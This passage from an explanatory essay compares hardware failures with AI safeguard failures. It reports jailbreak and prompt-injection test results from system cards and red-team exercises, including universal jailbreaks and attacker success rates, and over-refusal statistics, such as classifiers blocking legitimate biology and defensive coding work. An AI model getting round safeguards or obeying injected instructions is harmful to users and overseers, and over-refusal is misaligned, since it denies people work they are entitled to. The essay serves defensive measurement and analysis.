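| 2025 | SLAP and FLOP | Recent Apple | Private data from other web pages |
| 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Intel, 9th generation onwards | Operating-system memory, despite a hardware fix for Spectre |
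| 2025 | VMScape | AMD Zen 1 to 5 and some Intel | Memory of the software that manages a cloud customer's virtual machine |

In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors. Unlike Spectre-type leaks, it lets whoever controls a cloud server interfere with a customer's protected virtual machine. AMD's hardware is supposed to prevent this even if the cloud company itself is the attacker.

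The repairs measurably slow processors, because most of them stop the processor from working ahead at certain points or erase the history it uses to make predictions. The Retbleed paper measured a slowdown of 14% with AMD's fix and 39% with Intel's. Intel warned that its fix for Downfall could slow some kinds of work by as much as half, though it would have little effect on most programs.

Some protections slow programs much less on newer processors. *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) compared several generations of processors. For programs that use the operating system heavily, the total slowdown fell from about 30% to about 3%, because newer processors no longer needed the fixes that slowed programs the most. But a test of JavaScript, the language that runs in web pages, was still about 20% slower with the protections on.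 Turning the protections off is riskiest in browsers, because they constantly run programs written by strangers.

That slowdown is the best-documented harm from speculative execution. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of data through Spectre, Meltdown or their successors. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre attack programs on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, but they appeared to come from a commercial tool for testing security. People outside universities had therefore built usable attacks, but the discovery doesn't show that anyone had used one on a victim.

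A theft of this kind would be even harder to notice than a Rowhammer attack, which changes data in memory and often crashes the machine. Speculative attacks only read data, and Meltdown's discoverers warned from the start that an attack probably wouldn't appear in ordinary log files. Most large cloud systems also got the fixes quickly, so the lack of known thefts may partly reflect the fixes' success. We have no good way to separate these explanations using public evidence.

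### Processors that get sums wrong

The hospital's assistant might also run on a processor that sometimes multiplies incorrectly. Manufacturing defects or ageing can leave one core (one of the chip's processing units) with a fault that appears only with particular instructions, numbers or temperatures. Engineers call the result silent data corruption because the processor doesn't crash or report an error.

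Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) traced one example in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Files were going missing when a program decompressed them. The program calculated each file's size before writing it, but on one core of one machine the result was sometimes zero, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. The engineers eventually narrowed the fault to a single calculation. When the core raised 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the fraction, it returned 0 instead of 156, although it correctly returned 142 for the power of 52.

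*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes faulty processor cores at Google. One core encrypted data incorrectly but made the matching mistake when decrypting, so a program that tested its encryption on that core would have found no problem. When another core tried to decrypt the data, it got gibberish. In another case, a faulty core caused a storage system to lose data that was still in use.

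Three companies have published approximate rates, but they counted different things.

| Company | What it reported | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | A few per several thousand | Faulty cores per machine |
| Meta, 2021 | Hundreds among hundreds of thousands | Faulty processors per machine |
| Alibaba, 2023 | 3.61 per 10,000 | Faulty processors per processor tested |

Google's and Meta's figures both come to very roughly one per thousand machines. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) reports a rate of about one in 2,800 processors at Alibaba. This figure is more precise because it comes from systematic tests of more than a million processors. The three results are closer than they look, since a server often contains two processors. At Alibaba's rate, a hospital with 100 single-processor servers would have about a 4% chance of owning at least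 one faulty processor.

None of these figures is a failure rate per hour. A faulty processor may make a mistake every second or once a month, depending on its workload. Meta's account of training its Llama 3 language model comes closer to an hourly rate. During 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, silent data corruption caused 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions. That's about 280 interruptions per billion GPU-hours, counting only errors that somebody noticed and traced to their cause.

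Engineers found miscalculating processors in working data centres, where the faults had already lost files and corrupted databases, and then removed the processors to study them in the laboratory. The harm is confirmed, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the companies that run the data centres, and they haven't published how much data they lost or whether any customers were harmed.

The true rates are probably higher, because a test can find a fault only if it happens to run the faulty instruction on numbers that trigger the error. Alibaba caught about nine-tenths of its faulty processors before putting them into service, and regular tests found the rest later. Meta's engineers reported in 2022 that quick tests run alongside normal work found most faults within about two weeks, but others appeared only over months of longer testing. At Google, further investigation confirmed faults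 in only about half of the cores that engineers suspected. Some of the rest were healthy, and some may have had faults that the engineers couldn't reproduce. Most smaller organisations don't test their processors at all, and are likely to blame their software for errors that the hardware causes.

A simple protection is to do an important calculation on two processors and compare the answers. This doubles the computing needed, but two chips with separate manufacturing defects are very unlikely to make the same mistake. The comparison can miss a design error that both chips share. In 1994 a mathematician found that the original Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly, because Intel had left several entries out of a table the chip used for division. By Intel's estimate, the result was slightly wrong for about one in 9 billion random pairs of numbers. A second Pentium would have given the same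 wrong answer. Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips.

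## How often AI safeguards fail

The hospital can repeat an important calculation on a second processor, but it has no such check on the assistant's safeguards. Some of these are meant to make the assistant refuse harmful requests from its users, and others to stop it from obeying instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email. AI companies now measure how often both kinds fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published failure rates for a single model that ranged from 0.07% to 57%.

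The rates come from different tests. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what the testers counted as a failure, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence. The reader also needs to know how many legitimate requests the safeguard refused, because a chatbot could avoid helping criminals by refusing every request, including legitimate ones from nurses.

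### What models refuse without other protection

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests before they add other protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how well that training works with the company's other defences switched off. Testers sent single requests in seven languages on 16 subjects, including illegal drugs and violence. The requests were fixed in advance, not adapted to the model's replies. A reply counted as a failure if it helped with the harm.

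On its own, the model failed on 5.33% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones on the same subjects. In Anthropic's chat app, which adds the company's standing instructions to every conversation, it failed on 0.47% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. The instructions therefore prevented about nine-tenths of the failures but caused a few wrong refusals.

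Wrongly refused requests can still outnumber the harmful ones that get help, because most people who ask about sensitive subjects mean no harm. Suppose an app receives a million requests about such subjects, and 1,000 of them are harmful. At the published rates, it would help with about five of the harmful requests and refuse about 3,400 of the harmless ones.

The grading was strict. Many of the replies counted as failures discouraged drug use but included practical details the graders thought the model should have left out.

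Long conversations are harder for Fable 5.1. In another test, a second AI model plays a user and responds to its replies, and a conversation counts as a failure if Fable 5.1 gives even one bad reply. Fable 5.1 handled 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately without the app's instructions and 94% with them. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 percentage points.

Anthropic also tested the model as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, running each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones.

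OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards, so these requests were much harder to recognise than most of those behind Anthropic's better-looking figures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AI attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to beat earlier GPT models. If the 91.5% comes from such prompts, the choice of prompts explains part of the gap between the two models.

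OpenAI runs another test with attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attackers' *n* attempts. It did better than earlier models on this test too. Both kinds of test leave out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessors.

### From Constitutional Classifiers to Fable 5.1

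A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's current classifiers descend from Constitutional Classifiers, which it announced in January 2025. The "constitution" was a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. An AI model wrote thousands of examples of each kind, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on these examples.

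Anthropic tested its classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by an AI model. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computing power. This test didn't include attackers who could adapt, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any forbidden question.

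The successor, which came a year later, runs a check that takes very little computing on every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This design cut the extra computing to about 1%. The system wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In some 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

By June 2026 Anthropic was also using classifiers to stop Claude Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. SC Media describes a test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could go back and retry whenever a classifier blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. The failure rate per request must have been far lower, since the attacker had so many turns. Anthropic said that the tasks were mostly simple and that it had seen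 no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In about 100,000 attempts, they found no universal jailbreak and two that worked on a single task. Two in 100,000 isn't the failure rate, because the outsiders presumably spent most of their attempts learning what didn't work, and anyone who knew one of the two jailbreaks could have used it repeatedly until Anthropic fixed it.

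Despite the good results, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on the model within about three weeks of its launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about, so customers can't use it to predict how well the classifier would block the next one.

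People also disagree about what a jailbreak is. In June a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5 giving information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told Arghire that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are and aren't meant to stop. It also proposed a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

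The number of failures found in outside tests of Fable 5.1 also depends on the definition of failure. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the tests and sent over 6,500 requests. The testers never got a working attack program from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed these and counted none as failures, because it concluded that its policy allowed everything the model had supplied. In four of the 11 cases, however, the testers got a working program with help from a second AI model, and a stricter judge might count those four as failures.

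Two other companies found few failures. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to request information on 200 harmful or borderline subjects and got useful answers on two, both borderline.

Classifiers as strict as these also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. The size of the cut suggests that most of what the classifier had been blocking was work Anthropic was willing to allow. The cybersecurity classifiers still err on the side of blocking. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did, but more than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's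 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version in November, again describes strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has had more success at breaking safeguards than most outsiders. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But for one kind of biological misuse, the time its experts needed to find one rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The security vendor Penligent reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, up to its launch in July 2026. Some took only hours to find, though the testers knew more about the system than an ordinary user would.

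### Prompt injection

A prompt injection attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions, for example by sending private data to a stranger. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes five tests of such attacks. The "extra safeguards" in the table are mainly probes, which inspect material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that checks each action.

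| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tasks and attempts | How far the attacker could adapt | Attempts that succeeded, without extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | 37 tasks, rates given for 1 to 15 attempts | Not at all: fixed attacks that had worked on several models | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Web browsing | 110 tasks, 10 attempts each | Not to this model: attacks developed against an older one | 2.64% | 0% |
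| Operating a computer's screen | 14 tasks, 200 attempts each | Attacker optimised on the same tasks | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, first attacker | 40 tasks, 200 attempts each | Attacker trained on the same tasks, against older models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 tasks, 200 attempts each | As above, with longer and more varied training | 56.87% | 12.80% |

These tables count only attacks, so they don't show how often the probes wrongly interrupted an honest task.

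None of the 1,100 attacks attempted during web browsing succeeded. The attempts were made in groups of ten on the same task, and ten tries at one task may all fail for the same reason. Counting only the 110 tasks, the attacks would probably work on fewer than 2.7% of similar tasks. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Because the attacks were developed against an older model, the result doesn't measure how well this model resists attacks designed for it.

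The stronger coding attacker got through at least once on 36 of the 40 tasks, even with the probes on. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers can't usually practise on the exact task and each failed attempt raises the chance of detection. That seems fair for a company's private code, but it's less reassuring for a popular public tool, which an attacker can install and practise on for as long as they like.

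The same test exposed a conflict between two safeguards. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the test, and every successful attack was on one of those. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have flagged the most dangerous material, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a safeguard meant to stop people from misusing the model seems to have made honest users easier to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

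The numbers also depend heavily on how good the attacker is. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, with no extra safeguards. Seven months later, the first coding attacker in the table succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 9% of its attempts, and the stronger one on 57%. This is probably because the attackers improved, as they did with Rowhammer on graphics cards, rather than because the models got that much worse. Published defences have often done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than they did in their original tests.

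On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the trend has gone the other way. A single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without them and 57.1% with them. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts on only 2 of 14 tasks.

The mixed tasks allow the best comparison between companies because Gray Swan runs the test for several of them. Gray Swan developed the test with the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's US counterpart and AI developers. It takes the attacks from public competitions and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

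| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two companies used almost the same set of attacks, 1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI, but the models had different protections. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their probes and Astra with its safeguards on. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models as released to the public, with any protections included. The attacks came from competitions, and models that contestants attacked in those competitions tend to do worse, so Anthropic left them out of its comparison.

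In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The failure rate fell roughly 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 0.21% is the rate of successful prompt injection per query, while Astra's 8.5% is the rate over 15 attempts with attacks chosen because they work.

### Can the rate reach zero?

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection has been. Language models have no equivalent of parameterized queries. According to SuperAlign's summary of the NCSC's reasoning, a model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one stream, and current designs can't reliably separate the two. The agency advises organisations to make attacks less likely and to limit the damage when one succeeds.

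Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) makes the same comparison but is more hopeful. It agrees that no foolproof protection exists yet, and puts the best result from training models to rank their instructions at about 95%, or one failure in 20. But it describes an experimental method, ASIDE, in which the application marks each piece of text as instruction or data inside the model itself, so the model doesn't have to infer which is which. Red Hat considers this promising but imperfect. The NCSC's argument is about current models, and a different design could weaken it.

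In June 2026, NIST said its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved mathematically that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against hostile prompts. Guardrails are all the rules and filters that determine what an AI system may answer. NIST took the proof to imply that some prompt will always get past them.

The proof is in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which a peer-reviewed journal published in May 2026. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. For any checker of proofs about forbidden prompts, Vassilev argues, there is a true statement that the checker can never confirm. The argument has four steps:

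1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer.
2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that prints them is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm this for one such prompt. Then somebody could write a program that searches through all prompts and all proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
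4. That program would be short, because *n* is the only part of it that changes, and writing *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million, it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000, the whole is about 10,020 bits long, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the statement.

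The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that prints a certain prompt. A filter can block the prompt without computing that length. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't show that this follows. A filter that rejects everything is a counterexample, because it lets no hostile prompt through even though its checker, like any other, has truths it can't prove.

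Real models also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a long enough list could in principle give the right answer for each. Vassilev has a second version of the theorem for this case and points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt. That is a good practical reason to expect mistakes, but it doesn't make a perfect filter logically impossible.

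Every useful filter may well have some prompt that defeats it. People can phrase a request in endless ways, and the UK institute's record of breaking every system it tested is strong evidence. But such a prompt would exist both for a model that complies with half of all harmful requests and for one that fails on a single prompt nobody is likely to find. Its existence therefore doesn't establish how often a model fails or how long an attacker would have to search. The institute's times of 10 minutes and 7 hours are direct measurements of that search.

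Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem proving more than this. He notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works. He wants developers to keep searching for such prompts, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, until a new attack requires more resources than attackers have.

Software verification has a similar limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs. So no tool can decide for every program whether it computes what a given specification requires, unless all programs do or none do. But people have proved that the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert C compiler meet their specifications,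 because a proof about one program needn't work for any other, and developers can write the program in a way that makes the proof easier.

Turing's and Rice's results rule out an automatic checker that always gives an answer, never passes a bad program and never rejects a good one. A checker that may reject some good programs can meet the other two conditions, barring bugs in the checker itself. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects some programs that would never misuse memory, because it can't establish that they are safe.

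An AI system's designers can make the same trade, as CaMeL's do with fixed rules outside the model. The hospital could have its assistant refuse all but five tasks, each proven unable to reveal another patient's record. Neither Vassilev's theorem nor Rice's rules this out, but the staff would lose everything else the assistant could have done.

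## Whether the failure rates can be compared

The hospital can now choose between two versions of its assistant. One does only five tasks, each with a proof that it can't reveal another patient's record. The other does everything the staff want, with a classifier that screens for attacks. Suppose testers find that the classifier misses 1% of attacks, and an auditor estimates a 1% chance that the five-task version has a flaw an attacker could use. Under the comparable-risk argument, the hospital may treat equal risks alike, but these two risks are equal only on the first attempt.

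### When the attacker keeps trying

If the classifier fails independently on 1% of attempts, the chance that an attacker gets through at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a failure rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

The five-task version is deterministic, so if it contains no usable flaw, no number of attempts will break it. The 1% describes the auditor's uncertainty about the program, not how often the program fails, which is the distinction Littlewood and Rushby drew.

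| Attempts | Chance that a classifier with a 1% failure rate has failed at least once | Chance that the attacker has beaten a program with a 1% chance of a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

To match the program over 100 attempts, the classifier could fail on only about one attempt in 10,000.

A supporter of the argument can object that both columns depend on unrealistic assumptions. The middle column assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the classifier misses 10% of attacks on a tenth of the assistant's tasks and none on the rest. The average miss rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task has only about a 10% chance of success, because every attempt fails on the other 90% of tasks.

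Real attempts are correlated to some extent. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, so 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have included a success, but the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts only 78.6% of the time. This correlation helps the defender less if the attacker can switch tasks. Somebody who tries 100 different tasks once each, with a 1% chance of success on each, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

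Account bans also limit how many times an attacker can try. Suppose the assistant's supplier notices a fifth of failed attempts and closes the account each time. The attacker then has about a 4.8% chance of getting through before losing the account, however many attempts they planned. With 20 accounts, the chance is again about 63%, so how much bans help depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Bans do nothing against prompt injection by email, because the sender is an outsider with no account to lose.

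The last column assumes that an attacker finds any usable flaw at once and that the auditor has correctly judged which flaws are usable. In practice, finding one may take years. Suppose the five-task version has a 50% chance of containing a usable flaw, and each month of searching has a 2% chance of finding it if it exists. The risk is then 1% in the first month, 11% after a year and 46% after ten years. The risk never exceeds 50%, because there may be no flaw to find, whereas repeated independent attempts on the classifier eventually succeed. But if AI agents let the attacker search ten times as fast, the risk reaches 46% in the first year.

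Security certifiers already consider the attacker's effort. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) describes how evaluators under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, can approve a product with known, unfixed flaws if only a highly capable attacker could exploit them. They score an attack partly by the time and expertise it takes. Certifiers review a certificate when it expires or the product changes, but not when attacks become easier, so an old certificate may be based on an attack taking an expert months when an AI model can now do it in a day.

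The best reply to the repetition objection is therefore to state both risks as the chance that an attacker with a given budget succeeds within a given time. The UK AI Security Institute's search times, of 10 minutes for one model and 7 hours for another, are a step towards this. Critics are still right that a 1% failure rate per attempt is a much weaker result than a 1% chance that a program contains a usable flaw.

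### What testing can show

A common unit helps only if somebody can measure the risks. Testers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing fewer than one failure per billion hours, the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

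Two papers published in 1993 examined ways round this problem and found none that worked for the most critical software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair but on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

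*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for how far an observer with no prior opinion should trust a record without failures. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without a failure must either see a billion such hours first or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

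A company's good record with its development method provides some confidence, but not much. If ten earlier products all met their target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of missing it.

Supporters of the comparable-risk argument can use these results. If nobody can confirm by testing that flight software meets its target, it seems unfair to reject an AI safeguard because nobody can confirm that it meets the same target. Littlewood and Strigini still considered the target a reasonable requirement, since at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

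Critics can reply that a proof gives confidence that doesn't depend on testing. Most of the case for CompCert comes from its proof. Six CPU-years of testing with Csmith, or roughly 53,000 hours, found no wrong translation, but that result alone would only put the rate of such errors below about one per 17,500 hours of similar testing.

Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about proofs too. A proof may contain an error, and discovering the error doesn't reveal the program's failure rate, which could be very high or very low. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem at the time. CompCert and seL4 have since made that hope look much more reasonable, although both still depend on assumptions described earlier.

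People can measure failure rates at less extreme levels. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. If an automated tester made three million attempts on a chatbot and none succeeded, that would be enough to show a failure rate below one in a million for that kind of attempt.

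A test result applies only to the kind of attempt tested. Littlewood and Strigini require test inputs to be statistically representative of those in use. Engineers can record the inputs that a flight computer receives, but they cannot record the methods that future attackers will use. The same problem affects tests of ordinary software, but not a valid proof.

AI models also change too quickly to build up a long record. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November. A clean record for one version is weak evidence about the next, because retraining can change how the model responds to almost anything.

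### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

An occasional failure matters less if somebody can prevent it from happening again. Engineers repair software, hardware and AI models in different ways.

| What failed | Usual repair | Who has to act | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Change the faulty code | The developer, then everybody who runs the program | Other bugs, and copies that nobody updated |
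| Hardware | Replace the part, or work around the flaw in software | The manufacturer and the owner | The flaw itself, if the owner keeps the part |
| AI model | Retrain the model or add a classifier | The company that runs the model | Attacks that differ from those used in the retraining |

Critics emphasise that a repair is easier to check in a proved program than in a model. A developer who patches a proved program can run the proof checker again. Retraining a model on one attack may not stop the next and may weaken the model's defences elsewhere, so testers have to repeat all their tests. Software repairs carry some of this risk too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that testing can build confidence in a fix only if the program runs for a long time without trouble.

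Supporters can point to the third column. A company that runs its own model can add a classifier for every customer at once, whereas a software patch protects only the people who install it. Open-weight models lack this advantage because people download them and run them on their own computers.

The record of flaws found by AI in 2026 shows how slow software repair can be. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and also used it to search open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts for 22 May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives those for 2 November, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

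| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The stages don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports to maintainers without outside review. Some of those reports may be false alarms.

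By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% in May. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because maintainers fixed roughly three flaws a day while Anthropic reported 21. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken almost four years even if Anthropic had stopped reporting in November.

The true position may be somewhat better, because some of the reports were new and Anthropic can miss a fix that the maintainer doesn't announce. Some reported flaws may also not need fixing, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but Help Net Security relays a warning about May's similar figure that the reviewed flaws were probably not a random sample, so the rest may include more false alarms. Mythos also overstated how serious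 many flaws were. Of eight that it rated critical and that later entered the CVE catalogue, only one kept that rating.

The shortage is mainly of people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and businesses using an Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks.

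A patch also has to reach the people who run the software. Sistany cites figures from Verizon's annual data breach report on flaws that the US government lists as known to have been used by attackers. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers are often faster, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 that Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. An organisation that was attacked at the end of the first week and took 43 days to install the fix would be exposed for about five weeks.

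The flaws that remain may be worse than average. Sistany argues that teams first fix the flaws that are cheap to fix, while the expensive ones often lie in a system's basic design, where they are most valuable to attackers. There are exceptions, such as a memory error in code that reads files from strangers, which can be easy to fix and still very valuable to attackers. AI tools can write patches that pass the available tests for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks, but Sistany thinks testing, scheduling and distributing a fix usually cost more than writing it. This is plausible, but Sistany knows of no published cost breakdown that would settle it.

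This weakens one common contrast between software and AI. Critics say that patching a jailbreak achieves little because there is always another one. Sistany recalls that Eric Rescorla raised a similar doubt about ordinary software in 2004, since removing one bug hardly changes the number left to find if bugs are dense enough. Mythos's tens of thousands of possible flaws suggest that much widely used software has bugs that dense. Formal verification is the clearest exception, because a proof that a program never misuses memory rules out a whole category of bug, provided the assumptions hold and nobody weakens the specification.

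### How many flaws attackers use

Most software flaws never lead to a known attack. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google's analysts saw attackers use 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. Monthly disclosures more than doubled over that period, from 5,045 to 10,740.

The most worrying kind of flaw is a zero-day, which Google defines as one that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. According to Markovic, the average rose from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would have about 130 zero-days, well above the range of 60 to 100 a year that Charrier and colleagues give for recent years.

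Attackers also exploited more flaws that already had patches. Google counted 127 exploited flaws of all kinds in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose by about seven, and zero-days account for roughly three of those. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it fixes. If so, publishing a patch now puts people who don't install it in more danger than it used to.

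These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. They also count flaws rather than victims, so a zero-day used against one journalist's phone counts the same as one used against thousands of companies. There seems to be no equivalent yearly count of AI safeguards defeated in real use. Anyone who wants to show that AI does no more harm than ordinary software would need one, along with figures for the damage in each case.

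### A thousand small failures or one large one

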